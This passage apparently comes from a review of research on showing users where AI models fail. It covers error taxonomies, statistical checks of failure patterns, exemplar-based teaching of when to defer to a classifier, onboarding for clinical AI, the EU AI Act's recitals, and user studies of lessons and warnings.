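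However, ProbeLLM groups failures partly by what went wrong in the answer. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) take this further. They used a language model to analyse about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 sets of questions, and sorted them into 17 types. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question required. These types help developers find the cause of an error, but a user can't tell from her question that the model is about to reason badly. She could still use the list once she has the answer, for example to check that the answer covers every part of her question.

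### Is the pattern real?

A program that tries enough descriptions will find some that fit the errors by chance. If a developer tests 41 properties that have nothing to do with the errors, about two will look significant at the usual 5% level.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a check called JANUS. It starts with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the error rates of questions with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels at random and repeats the comparison to show how large a difference chance alone can produce. Properties that pass this test must also show a difference in the same direction, of at least 10 percentage points, on a second set of questions.

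The researchers tested JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, the model had to look up codes in linked tables, and the researchers had made some of the lookups longer on purpose. The model got 65% of the questions with longer lookups wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. On samples from two public question sets, JANUS tested 7 properties in one and 41 in the other and confirmed none, though the model got 44% and 51% of the questions wrong.

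This doesn't show that those errors were random. Each sample had at most 150 questions, and in simulations JANUS confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of being confirmed, the difference had to be about 36 points on one set and 46 on the other. A developer who finds no pattern in a small test shouldn't tell users that there isn't one.

Current models are much better at proposing patterns, but people still have to check those patterns. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients defined by two or three conditions, such as age and a symptom. GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times. It could get predictions for any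 patient it made up, but it didn't see inside the models, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of those that failed described something real but very small, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. A doctor who received the whole list would learn the important weakness along with many trivial or false ones.

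Liu and Yang knew what they had planted, and GPT-6 Astra could query the models without limit. A hospital has to check a proposed pattern on real patients. It should collect new X-rays that fit the description, including those the detector reads correctly, and count the errors. If the detector gets 2 of 10 such X-rays wrong, its true error rate on them could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. If it gets 11 of 50 wrong, the range narrows to 13% to 35%. One hospital may need years to collect 50 fractures in patients with a rare condition such as Paget's disease, so it would probably have to pool cases with other hospitals before it could tell doctors how often the detector fails.

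## Which few examples should a user see, and in what form?

A hospital that knows where its hip detector fails may still have only an hour to teach each doctor, enough for perhaps ten X-rays. The ten most serious failures could be a poor choice, because several might teach the same lesson and others might involve patients for whom the doctor already ignores the detector.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) gives a method for choosing such a set, based on a mathematical model of how a person learns from examples.

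### A model of the learner

In the model, the doctor begins with a habit, g₀, of relying on the AI in some cases and not in others. She might rely on it whenever she thinks her own reading is likely to be wrong. Each teaching example zᵢ then leaves her with a lesson rᵢ, which is 1 for "rely on the AI" and 0 for "decide for yourself". She applies the lesson to a new case x only if the two cases are similar enough. The examples that bear on x are

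B(x) = { i | K(x, zᵢ) > γᵢ }

Here K measures similarity, and she applies lesson i only when a case's similarity exceeds γᵢ. The researchers call γᵢ a radius, although raising it makes the region smaller.

If B(x) is empty, she falls back on her habit. Otherwise the examples in B(x) vote, and the more similar ones count for more:

share of the vote for relying = Σ K(x, zᵢ) rᵢ / Σ K(x, zᵢ)

Suppose the doctor's habit is to accept the detector's output, and she remembers two cards. Card P shows a fracture that the detector missed in a patient with Paget's disease. Its lesson is to read the X-ray herself, and its radius is 0.6. Card W shows weakened bone with a faint fracture that she missed and the detector found. Its lesson is to rely on the detector, and its radius is 0.5.

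| New X-ray | Similarity to P | Similarity to W | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.55 | Both cards apply, and P outvotes W, so she reads it herself |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.70 | Only W applies, so she relies on the detector |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.20 | Neither applies, so she follows her habit and relies on it |

The idea draws on psychological research suggesting that people often make decisions by recalling similar experiences. But the model assumes the doctor has a perfect memory and a fixed level of skill at reading X-rays. It also requires someone to supply K. The researchers suggest using a neural network's embeddings, which may not reflect what looks similar to a doctor.

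### Choosing the cards one at a time

The program needs an archive of cases with known answers. For each case it works out the better action by comparing the AI's loss with the loss to expect from the person deciding alone. It then builds the teaching set step by step:

1. It simulates an untaught doctor on the whole archive and adds up her losses.
2. It tries adding each case in turn, with each possible radius, and simulates her again.
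3. It keeps the case and radius that reduce her losses the most, then repeats the search for the next card.

A consistency condition can limit the choice of radius by requiring at least a share α of the cases inside a region to have the same best action as the example at its centre. Every case must have that best action if α = 1, and the condition has no effect if α = 0.

This is a greedy method, meaning it takes the best next step without looking ahead, so it can miss the best overall set. Suppose an untaught doctor makes 100 errors. Card A would prevent 30 of them, and cards B and C would prevent 25 each. Of A's 30 errors, B would also prevent 15 and C the other 15, while B and C have none in common. If there is time for two cards, the greedy method picks A and then either B or C, which prevents only 10 more errors, for a total of 40. Picking B and C would have prevented 50.

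Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag prove a limit on how much the greedy choice can lose:

L(D) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D*) + (1/e) L(∅)

L(D) is the doctor's total loss after learning from the greedy set, L(D*) is her loss after the best set of the same size, and L(∅) is her loss with no teaching. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set would bring. In the example it achieves 80%.

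The proof requires that α = 1 and that the doctor learn exactly the radius the program intended. Under those conditions, two cards that apply to the same archived case never give opposite advice, so a new card can't bring back errors that an old one prevented. A card also never prevents more errors late in the lesson than it would have earlier. The 63% figure follows from this property, called submodularity.

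Perfect consistency is hard to achieve. If the detector is right on half the X-rays of deformed bones, the best action may differ from one such X-ray to the next, and a perfectly consistent region could shrink to a handful of cases. The guarantee also covers only the archive from which the program chose the cards, not future patients.

### How much does the program need to know about the person?

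The researchers first tested the method on simulated people answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The passages fell into 15 groups by topic, and both the person and the AI had a randomly drawn error rate for each group. In the version below, the person was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often. The table compares accuracy after 30 teaching examples with that of the best possible rule, which always picks whichever has the lower error rate.

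| What the program had to work with | Gap to the best possible rule, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full information about the person | 6.4 |
| No knowledge of the person's initial habit | 6.9 |
| Full information, but the person learned each radius imprecisely | 9.7 |
| No knowledge of the person's own errors | 13.5 |
| No knowledge of either, and imprecise radii | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

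With full information, teaching closed about 62% of the gap. Without knowledge of the person's own errors, it closed about 19%, and the results varied widely over the ten runs. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply to these figures because the researchers ran this test with α = 0.

A hospital would therefore have to find out how well its doctors read different kinds of hip X-ray without the detector. Rough figures might be enough, because in a further simulation the estimated error rates could be off by as much as 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss.

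Careful selection seems to matter most when the lesson has very few examples. In another simulation, the task was to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle in small photos. The simulated expert was perfect on six kinds and guessed on the rest. Four greedily chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four chosen only to cover the range of photos raised it to 94.6%. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%.

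### A lesson in four stages

The simulated people learned whatever the program showed them. For real people, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag designed a lesson with four stages for each example. In a hospital it might go like this:

1. The doctor reads the X-ray and either gives her own answer or lets the detector answer.
2. She sees the correct answer, the detector's answer and the action she should have taken.
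3. She sees two contrasting X-rays from the edge of the region, along with a short description of what the cases in the region have in common.
4. She writes a rule that describes the region and what to do there.

The first stage gives her evidence about her own reading. The fourth makes her reflect on the example and shows a trainer what she has understood. One participant in the 2021 experiment, who had just seen the AI fail on a question about plants, correctly wrote, "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another wrote after the same example that the AI "isn't good at multi-faceted questions about continental species", which is too narrow to help with most plant questions. Participants' rules stayed on the screen while they answered later questions, whether or not the rules were right. A hospital could have somebody check each rule first.

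### Why show a pair?

One of the two X-rays in the third stage is the least similar case that still belongs to the region, and the other lies just outside it. The best action is different for each.

Suppose bone density is scored from 0 to 100, and the detector misses every fracture below a certain density and finds every fracture above it. A doctor who sees misses at 12, 20 and 31 knows that the limit is above 31, but it could be 35 or 90. If she also sees a fracture that the detector found at 38, she knows that the limit is between 31 and 38, whereas ten more misses below 31 would not have narrowed the range.

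Real failures are less orderly. If the detector also makes occasional random errors, a pair may show her only a fluke. The two cases also need to be alike in other respects, or she can't tell which difference matters. Several pairs from different parts of the edge would help with both problems.

The 2021 experiment can't show how much the pairs contributed, because its comparison group received neither the pairs nor the descriptions of the regions.

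Some evidence about what people want from such pairs comes from Akbarova and colleagues, who interviewed six participants from their survey of software professionals, three researchers and three practitioners. The interviewees were judging the limits of ordinary programs, not AI models, but much of what they said would apply to a failure card. They wanted the explanation to state what happens on both sides of the boundary, and they asked for further pairs close to the first. Some wanted brief explanations that they could expand, though this may partly reflect the study's limit of 150 characters per explanation. Akbarova and colleagues also recommend letting users question an explanation in a live conversation.

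Unrealistic cases annoyed some survey participants. One pointed out that nobody is 20 centimetres tall, though they understood that the aim was to test extremes. Another saw no use in a pair whose outputs belonged to the same class of behaviour. A doctor might likewise see no use in two hip X-rays with the same output, unless the card shows that the detector was right about only one of them.

An incorrect explanation can do more damage than a vague one. In one pair, a program turned the years 199 and 200 into "0199" and "0200". GPT-4.1's explanation was that the output had gone from three digits to four, though both outputs have four. Its median usefulness rating was 2 out of 5. Anyone could catch this error by counting the digits, but a doctor reading a false description of a failure pattern usually has nothing to check it against.

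### What should users learn before they start?

Doctors seem to want a general picture of an AI model before they use it. In *Hello AI* (2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual outputs, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limits, its point of view and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

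Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), some of whom had worked on that study, tried to supply this information in training slides for an assistant that grades prostate cancer. They describe the work in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*. The usual accuracy figures were of little use to pathologists, who couldn't turn them into a plan, partly because they didn't know how their own accuracy compared with the model's on each type of case. The pathologists also asked how well the model performed on difficult samples, such as crushed tissue, and at first the team couldn't answer because nobody had labelled the samples that way.

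Participants found one explicit piece of advice the most useful part of the slides. The team had discovered that the assistant could help pathologists avoid grading the mildest cancers, grade group 1, as grade group 2. In the slides, they therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the assistant's answer carefully if it was group 1. The advice starts from the pathologist's first impression, so she can tell when it applies. A version for the hip detector might be "If the bone looks deformed and the output is 'no fracture', read the X-ray again before you accept it."

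Cai and colleagues also found it important to show one or two errors that would bewilder a pathologist. For example, the model may mark half of a gland as cancer and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. They wanted to show these errors partly to protect trust, since an odd mistake might otherwise make people doubt a model that is usually reliable. A few participants said the warnings had made such errors less startling. So the same kind of example can make users more careful or more forgiving, depending on what users are shown with it.

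It is less clear whether the lessons last. Participants could reread a short summary in each of the study's eight weeks, but only nine of the 17 who gave feedback mentioned the advice about grade groups. The table compares the two groups' accuracy.

| Group | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Brought up the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Did not bring it up | 69% | 72% |

Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing who had mentioned the advice, and note that it can't establish a cause. The nine may have paid more attention to the assistant in general. One participant found it hard to absorb the material before seeing how the tool worked, which is a reason to repeat the main lessons once people have started using it.

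A card could also include the consequence of each error, as in Jin and colleagues' mock-up. The pathologists reacted far more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms. They expected to catch a false alarm when they reviewed the marked area, but nothing would direct them to a tumour the model had missed. A useful card would therefore show how bad the outcome was and whether a doctor was likely to have noticed the mistake. None of these studies tested whether stating the consequence changes what people decide.

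Researchers have only recently begun to study such training. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*. They wrote that it was still poorly understood how to introduce AI systems to people without a technical background.

### Examples at the moment of decision

Training before use only helps if the doctor later recognises a case that the lesson covers. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* reports that users had some difficulty matching new questions to descriptions of a model's failures. An interface can do some of this matching by retrieving similar cases while users decide.

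*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface for heart traces. Its model sorts single heartbeats into a normal class and three abnormal ones. The model was right on 98.3% of test beats overall but on only about 70% in two of the abnormal classes. For each new beat, the interface finds the 50 training beats whose internal representations in the model are most similar. It shows how many belong to each class and lets the user overlay any of them. The overlaid lines merge into one clear trace when the beats are alike and form a tangle when they differ.

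Eleven physicians and three medical students tried both the interface and a more common kind of explanation, which highlights the parts of the trace that most affected the model's output. They saw 12 beats with each, four of which the model got wrong. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

| Model's prediction | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and an editor |
|---|---|---|---|
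| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlights, people accepted wrong predictions at least as readily as correct ones. Half of the participants leaned towards the right answer at some point and then talked themselves out of it. One began to say that a beat wasn't normal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found reasons to agree.

The neighbours gave people evidence for questioning the model's answer. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal beats, and the model classified the new beat as normal. A participant noticed that the normal beats had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, while the new beat and its neighbours from one abnormal class did not. The participant correctly rejected the model's answer.

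With 14 participants and four wrong predictions per version, these percentages are rough. People who didn't agree with a wrong prediction didn't necessarily reach the right answer, because they often wanted more information before deciding. That may be the right response for a doctor about to send a patient home.

The interface chose these neighbours for their similarity, not because the model had failed on them. A system that retrieved only failures would also need to show how often the model was right on similar cases. Suppose the detector was right on 46 of the 50 archived X-rays most like the current one. If the doctor sees only the four failures, she may conclude that the output is worthless, even though it was right on 92% of similar hips. It would be better to show her the nearest failure beside the nearest success, with the total number of each.

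Drawing cases on top of one another works for heart traces because each trace is a single line. Suresh and colleagues suggest placing images side by side, as they did in a prototype for sketches. X-rays would probably also need to be shown side by side.

### Letting users change the input

The editor in the third version lets users stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a heartbeat and see how the neighbours change. Suresh and colleagues chose these operations with a cardiologist to match how doctors think about a trace. Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test ideas about the model.

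One participant suspected that the model had called a beat ventricular (starting in the heart's lower chambers) because the beat was narrow. When the participant stretched the beat, its neighbours became more normal, which made the participant surer that it was ventricular. But another participant pointed out that ventricular beats are typically broad. The experiment confirmed a guess about the model's behaviour but did not show that the model's answer was correct.

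Editing an input shows the user where the model's output changes, which is the decision boundary, but not which output is correct, because an altered heartbeat has no ground truth. An edit can still reveal an error if it shouldn't affect the answer. If a doctor brightens an X-ray slightly, the diagnosis should stay the same. If the detector's output switches from "fracture" to "no fracture", one of the two outputs must be wrong, and she knows not to rely on either. Several participants made small changes to check for this, and one lost some faith in the model's ability to separate two classes when its answer changed easily.

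Editing also takes expertise, and the medical students often couldn't think of anything to test. Adding the editor barely changed how often people accepted wrong predictions, so a hospital with a limited budget should probably start with the similar cases.

### Does the law require examples of limitations?

The European Union's AI Act encourages such examples, but the passage that mentions them doesn't require them. To make the instructions for high-risk AI systems easier to understand, *Recital 72* calls for illustrative examples "where appropriate", for instance of a system's limitations and of the uses it is and isn't meant for. A recital explains the reasoning behind a law. According to *Recitals*, an online guide to the Act, it isn't binding by itself, but courts and regulators can turn to it when an article's wording is unclear.

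The wording also allows a developer to give a made-up example of a limitation instead of a real failure with its ground truth. The instructions are for "deployers", the people or organisations that use a system under their own authority. For the hip detector, the deployer would usually be the hospital, which would still have to pass the examples on to its doctors.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending regulation adopted in May 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The hip detector would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device. Developers who follow the official European standards will be presumed to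 comply with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

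## Do people use AI advice better after being shown where it fails?

Sometimes they do. Lessons about an AI's failures have made people more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurred photos, but not at answering exam questions. Warnings during a task have helped health workers assess how stroke patients move.

The lessons usually covered the AI's strengths as well as its failures. Edge-case-based reasoning would require choosing the failures based on the harm they could cause, but none of the lessons did this.

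### Lessons before the task

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested their four-stage lesson on 150 US crowd workers in three groups of 50. The workers answered questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers had removed a sentence from each pair, so workers couldn't always be sure of the answer and had a reason to consult the AI.

The AI was simulated. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as musicians or films, and randomly made the AI always right or always wrong on each one, so the boundary between what it got right and what it got wrong was about as clear as a learner could hope for. They had first looked at a real model, but it had only a few small error regions.

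The taught group worked through nine examples, each from a different topic, and then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven of the 15. For each question, workers could write their own answer or press a button to let the AI answer, but they couldn't see its answer first. The untaught group, however, could see the AI's answer before deciding. The third group had a different lesson based on LIME, a technique that highlights the words that most influenced an AI's output.

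The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. A perfect score is 100.

| | Taught | Untaught, could see the AI's answer | Rival lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| Questions workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 49% | 45% |

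The 95% intervals for the overall scores extend 3.4 points either way, so the taught and untaught groups did about equally well.

The taught workers were poor at choosing which questions to leave to the AI. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so workers who chose at random would have scored about 47% on the questions they left to it. The taught group scored 50.7% on theirs. A worker who left only the seven questions the AI got right and scored 60% on the other eight would have scored 79% overall.

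The taught group did better than the untaught group on the questions they answered themselves, but the different screens may explain some of the gap. Untaught workers could press the button whenever the AI's answer matched their own, which was quicker than entering the answer. That would move easy questions from the second row of the table to the third, lowering the untaught group's score in the second row and raising it in the third. The researchers suggest this use of the button as a reason for the untaught group's higher score in the third row.

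The comparison with the rival lesson is fairer because neither group could see the AI's answers during the test. The taught group scored about 5 points higher overall, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 10 points. This shows that one lesson worked better than the other, but not how much the taught group's lesson helped, because no group took the test with neither a lesson nor the AI's answers.

In the taught group, 25 of 50 workers wrote down the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the rival group. Another 14 taught workers wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question. For example, "AI is good at people" is too broad if the topic is musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

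Among the workers who were taught, those who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. The lessons may not have caused this difference, because the two groups weren't randomly assigned, and careful workers may have written both better lessons and better answers. The breakdown of the scores suggests this too. A lesson about the AI's failures should mainly improve scores on the questions workers left to the AI, but the gap was smaller on those questions (53.4 against 50.0) than on the ones workers answered themselves (73.9 against 60.6). Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag also note that people who had written accurate lessons often didn't follow them.

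### A real model and ready-made descriptions

Mozannar and colleagues later tested lessons about two real models. These lessons used the descriptions from IntegrAI.

For the traffic-light task, people recruited through the website Prolific, 50 in each group, judged 20 blurred road photos. An image-recognition model gave its answer, a confidence score and a box around any light it found. In each lesson, the user judged a photo and learned whether she and the AI were right. She then saw a description of the region the photo came from, the accuracy of people and the AI there, and a gallery of similar photos. Any lesson she got wrong came up a second time.

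In the second task, people answered MMLU exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. They had lessons on seven regions and answered 15 questions in each condition.

During the test, when a case fell inside one of the regions, some users also saw that region's description and a recommendation to accept or ignore the AI. The table shows each group's accuracy and how it compares with that of users who had the AI's help but no teaching. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the paper's standard errors and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

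| Group | Traffic lights | Difference from untaught users, in points | Exam questions | Difference from untaught users, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | | 72.9% | |
| People alone | 78.5% | | 52.8% | |
| Untaught users with the AI | 77.2% | | 75.0% | |
| Lessons | 82.6% | +5.4 (1.7 to 9.1) | 74.4% | −0.6 (−5.3 to 4.1) |
| Practice on regions found by Domino, without descriptions | 80.4% | +3.2 (−0.7 to 7.1) | Not tested | |
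| Recommendations only | 81.4% | +4.2 (−0.3 to 8.7) | 69.8% | −5.2 (−10.1 to −0.3) |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | +2.7 (−1.2 to 6.6) | 73.7% | −1.3 (−6.2 to 3.6) |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights, even after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). The paper gives the gain as 5.2% in one place and 5.4% in another, and the group averages support the second figure. Users who took the lessons also spent about two seconds less per photo and pressed the "use AI" button more often, on 26% of photos instead of 17%. If success had been defined as relying on the AI less, this result would have counted as a failure.

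Why the lessons worked is less clear. The group that practised on Domino's regions received feedback on each example but no descriptions, and its gain was not statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit came from more than familiarity with the task. But the full lessons beat this practice by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

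The users who got no lessons also knew something about where the AI failed, because everyone received a card with its overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photo. For example, the AI was right on 90% of photos with more than five traffic lights, but on only 62% of those with one to four. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to such a card. The traffic-light figures would be hard to use, though, because a user who can count the lights doesn't need the AI's help to find one.

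The lessons made no clear difference on the exam questions, although the interval includes gains of up to 4 points. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points when users saw recommendations without lessons, but the p-value after correction was 0.101, so the drop could plausibly be due to chance. These users also took six seconds longer per question.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations had already served part of the lessons' purpose. Some included a statement that the question couldn't be answered from the information given, which would make users cautious without any training. The researchers also point out that the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, who were right on only 53% of the questions. If the AI was right half the time in a weak subject, a user who answered every question in that subject themselves would gain just three correct answers per hundred.

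### Can users learn to predict the errors?

Team accuracy can hide what users have learned, so in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain, and why. The exam questions and descriptions came from the 2023 experiment, but participants didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

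Twenty participants each judged the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and eighteen did better the second time. The average improvement was large compared with how much people varied (Cohen's d = 0.88) and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). Scores rose by 20 percentage points among people without graduate training in computer science and by 11 among those with it.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag also describe an earlier tutorial, in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) used seven hand-picked examples to teach crowd workers about an AI that answers questions about pictures. The workers became better at detecting the AI's failures.

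However, there are reasons to doubt the size of the improvement in the 2025 study. No control group judged the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about them again. The researchers also recruited participants from their own network of doctoral students and friends, because some of the six people in a Prolific pilot had given nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. Friends of the researchers may try harder than other users, and the lesson may need more explanation than most users would get.

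The scoring is also a problem. The instructions on the test screens suggest that a judgement counted as correct if it followed the taught guidelines. For example, a participant who had learned that the AI often gets maths wrong could score a point for avoiding it on a maths question that it had got right. The score would then show whether people had learned the guidelines and could apply them, which is not quite the same as whether they could anticipate the AI's errors.

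Stringham and colleagues also added questions that fitted none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the guidelines too widely. The right response to these was apparently "uncertain". Participants scored 0% on them before the lesson and 63% afterwards. But before the lesson they had no descriptions to compare the questions with, so they could hardly have known what "uncertain" meant. These questions could account for a good part of the overall improvement. Across the 14 named exam subjects, weighted equally, the average gain was only about 10 points.

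That average also combines large gains with large losses:

| Subject | Score before the lesson | Score after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The descriptions name most of the subjects on which people improved, but none of the four on which they got worse. People seem to have matched some of those four to the wrong description. According to one description, the AI does well on sociology, and people may have taken this to include moral scenarios. They expected the AI to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios before the lesson and on three afterwards.

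In this case, a lesson about a strength led people to trust the AI where it was weak. Similarly, a doctor who learns that the hip detector is reliable on arthritic bones might then trust it on every patient with worn or misshapen joints. A list of an AI's strengths needs clear limits as much as a list of its failures does.

### Warnings during the task

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested warnings shown alongside the cases. Each of 225 crowd workers either told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classified satellite images, or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from a simulated AI, and 25 had both the AI and the warnings. The researchers later excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check.

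Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. The warnings appeared on the ten cases in the weak groups and gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case or named two classes it often confused. The AI got 73% of all the cases right, although the researchers had told users it was 90% accurate.

People with both the AI and the warnings did better than people working alone on reviews (by 6 to 22 points) and on birds (by 0 to 16 points), but there was no clear difference on satellite images. More importantly, the overall difference between them and people who had the AI without the warnings was not significant in any of the three tasks.

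With birds, the warnings helped on one of the two groups where the AI was weak, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People could tell these woodpeckers apart on their own but did worse when they saw the AI's answers. The warnings restored their accuracy.

On satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time. The warnings made no clear difference on images the AI tended to confuse, such as clouds and glaciers, perhaps because people could already see when the AI was wrong.

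On the reviews, people working alone were right only 56% of the time, and warnings didn't help people on the groups of reviews where the AI was weak. This is surprising because there were only two possible answers, so if an AI is right on one review in five, a user who always chooses the opposite answer will be right on four in five. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning such as "the opposite answer is usually right for this type of review" might have worked better.

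They also argue that the warnings encouraged people to rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. Warnings about an AI's weak spots may well make users trust it more, but the data provide little support for this. People with warnings didn't do significantly better on ordinary cases than people who had only the AI, and they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or helpful.

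Users may need practice before such warnings help. At first, people judging reviews did no better with the warnings than without them. With each case, the accuracy of people who had warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points on reviews and 0.3 on birds. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so further studies are needed to test the result.

Lee and Teo, in *RuleEdit*, tested warnings about individual patients. Their 21 participants were nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 other health workers and students. They watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if to drink, and assessed the quality of the movement, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's assessment. Each participant made 14 final decisions with ordinary AI help and 14 with added warnings, in an order that varied between participants. The AI was wrong on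 four decisions in each set of 14.

The warnings came from three simple rules, each of which assessed the movement using one measurement. If the rules' assessments differed from the AI's, the system pointed this out.

| | Ordinary AI help | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Accepted the AI when it was right | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 41.6% | 62.1% |
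| Changed a correct answer to a wrong one | 12.7% | 4.7% |

The warnings raised accuracy by 12.3 points over ordinary AI help. The paper's headline figure of 14.2 points is the improvement over what participants had achieved alone. Both experts and novices improved. The warnings reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which a general reminder to be careful would probably not do. But participants still accepted 38% of the AI's wrong answers. Each of the 21 participants saw four wrong answers from the AI, so the increase in correct rejections was about 17 of 84 decisions.

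The warnings also gave participants a second opinion, because the rules produced their own answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of knowing that the AI might be wrong from the benefit of having a better clue to the right answer. Disagreement between the rules and the AI detected the AI's errors better than measures of the AI's own uncertainty did, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.46 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

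### Why do the results differ?

| Task | AI | When users learned about failures | Change compared with AI help alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | Simulated | Before | No clear change, but the untaught group saw the AI's answers |
| Traffic lights | Real | Before | +5.4 points |
| Exam questions | GPT-3.5 | Before | No clear change |
| Hotel reviews | Simulated | During | No clear change |
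| Satellite images | Simulated | During | No clear change |
| Birds | Simulated | During | No clear change overall, better on woodpeckers |
| Stroke patients' movements | Real | During | +12.3 points |

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the benefit of warnings depends on how obvious the AI's failures are and whether people can correct them. This fits most of the results. Warnings are unnecessary if people can already see the error, as they perhaps could with the satellite images. They are useless if people can't do better themselves, as seems to have been the case with the hotel reviews and some of the exam questions. They help most with errors that people overlook but can correct once they look again, as with the woodpeckers.

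For the hip detector, the best lessons would therefore be about fractures that a doctor might miss at a glance but would find on a second look. She can also order a CT scan, whereas the people in these experiments could only fall back on their own judgement. A warning could help her even with a fracture that nobody can see on the X-ray, so these experiments may underestimate the benefit in medicine.

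Teaching people where an AI fails may not help them, even when its errors follow a clear pattern. The AI in the 2021 experiment always failed on certain topics, yet workers who had been taught about its failures did barely better than chance at choosing what to leave to it. The traffic-light model's errors followed a less clear pattern, but lessons about it did help. All the results for language models come from GPT-3.5. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, so a similar lesson would have less to correct.

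Warnings during a task produced both the largest gain, on stroke patients, and the largest apparent loss, on exam questions, so timing alone can't explain the results. A warning's content may matter more. The stroke warnings pointed to evidence about the patient in the video, while the exam recommendations gave general advice about a group of questions. In the heart-trace study, the similar past cases that helped doctors question wrong predictions were similarly specific. But no experiment has compared specific and general warnings on the same task.

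On the exam questions, the 2023 and 2025 experiments used the same descriptions but reached opposite conclusions. Stringham and colleagues see this as evidence that the outcome measure matters. It probably does, but the participants, the control group and the scoring also changed. To isolate the effect of the measure, researchers would have to ask the same people both to predict the AI's errors and to answer the questions, and compare them with an untaught group that did both.

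The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues measured people's willingness to use an AI by how much they bid for it, and they bid less after seeing more errors. But the main analysis averages the bids over simple and complex diagrams, so it doesn't show whether people bid less only for the diagrams where the tool was likely to fail or for all of them. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less after five errors on easy diagrams than people who did so at least weekly. This suggests that newcomers may be more easily put off.

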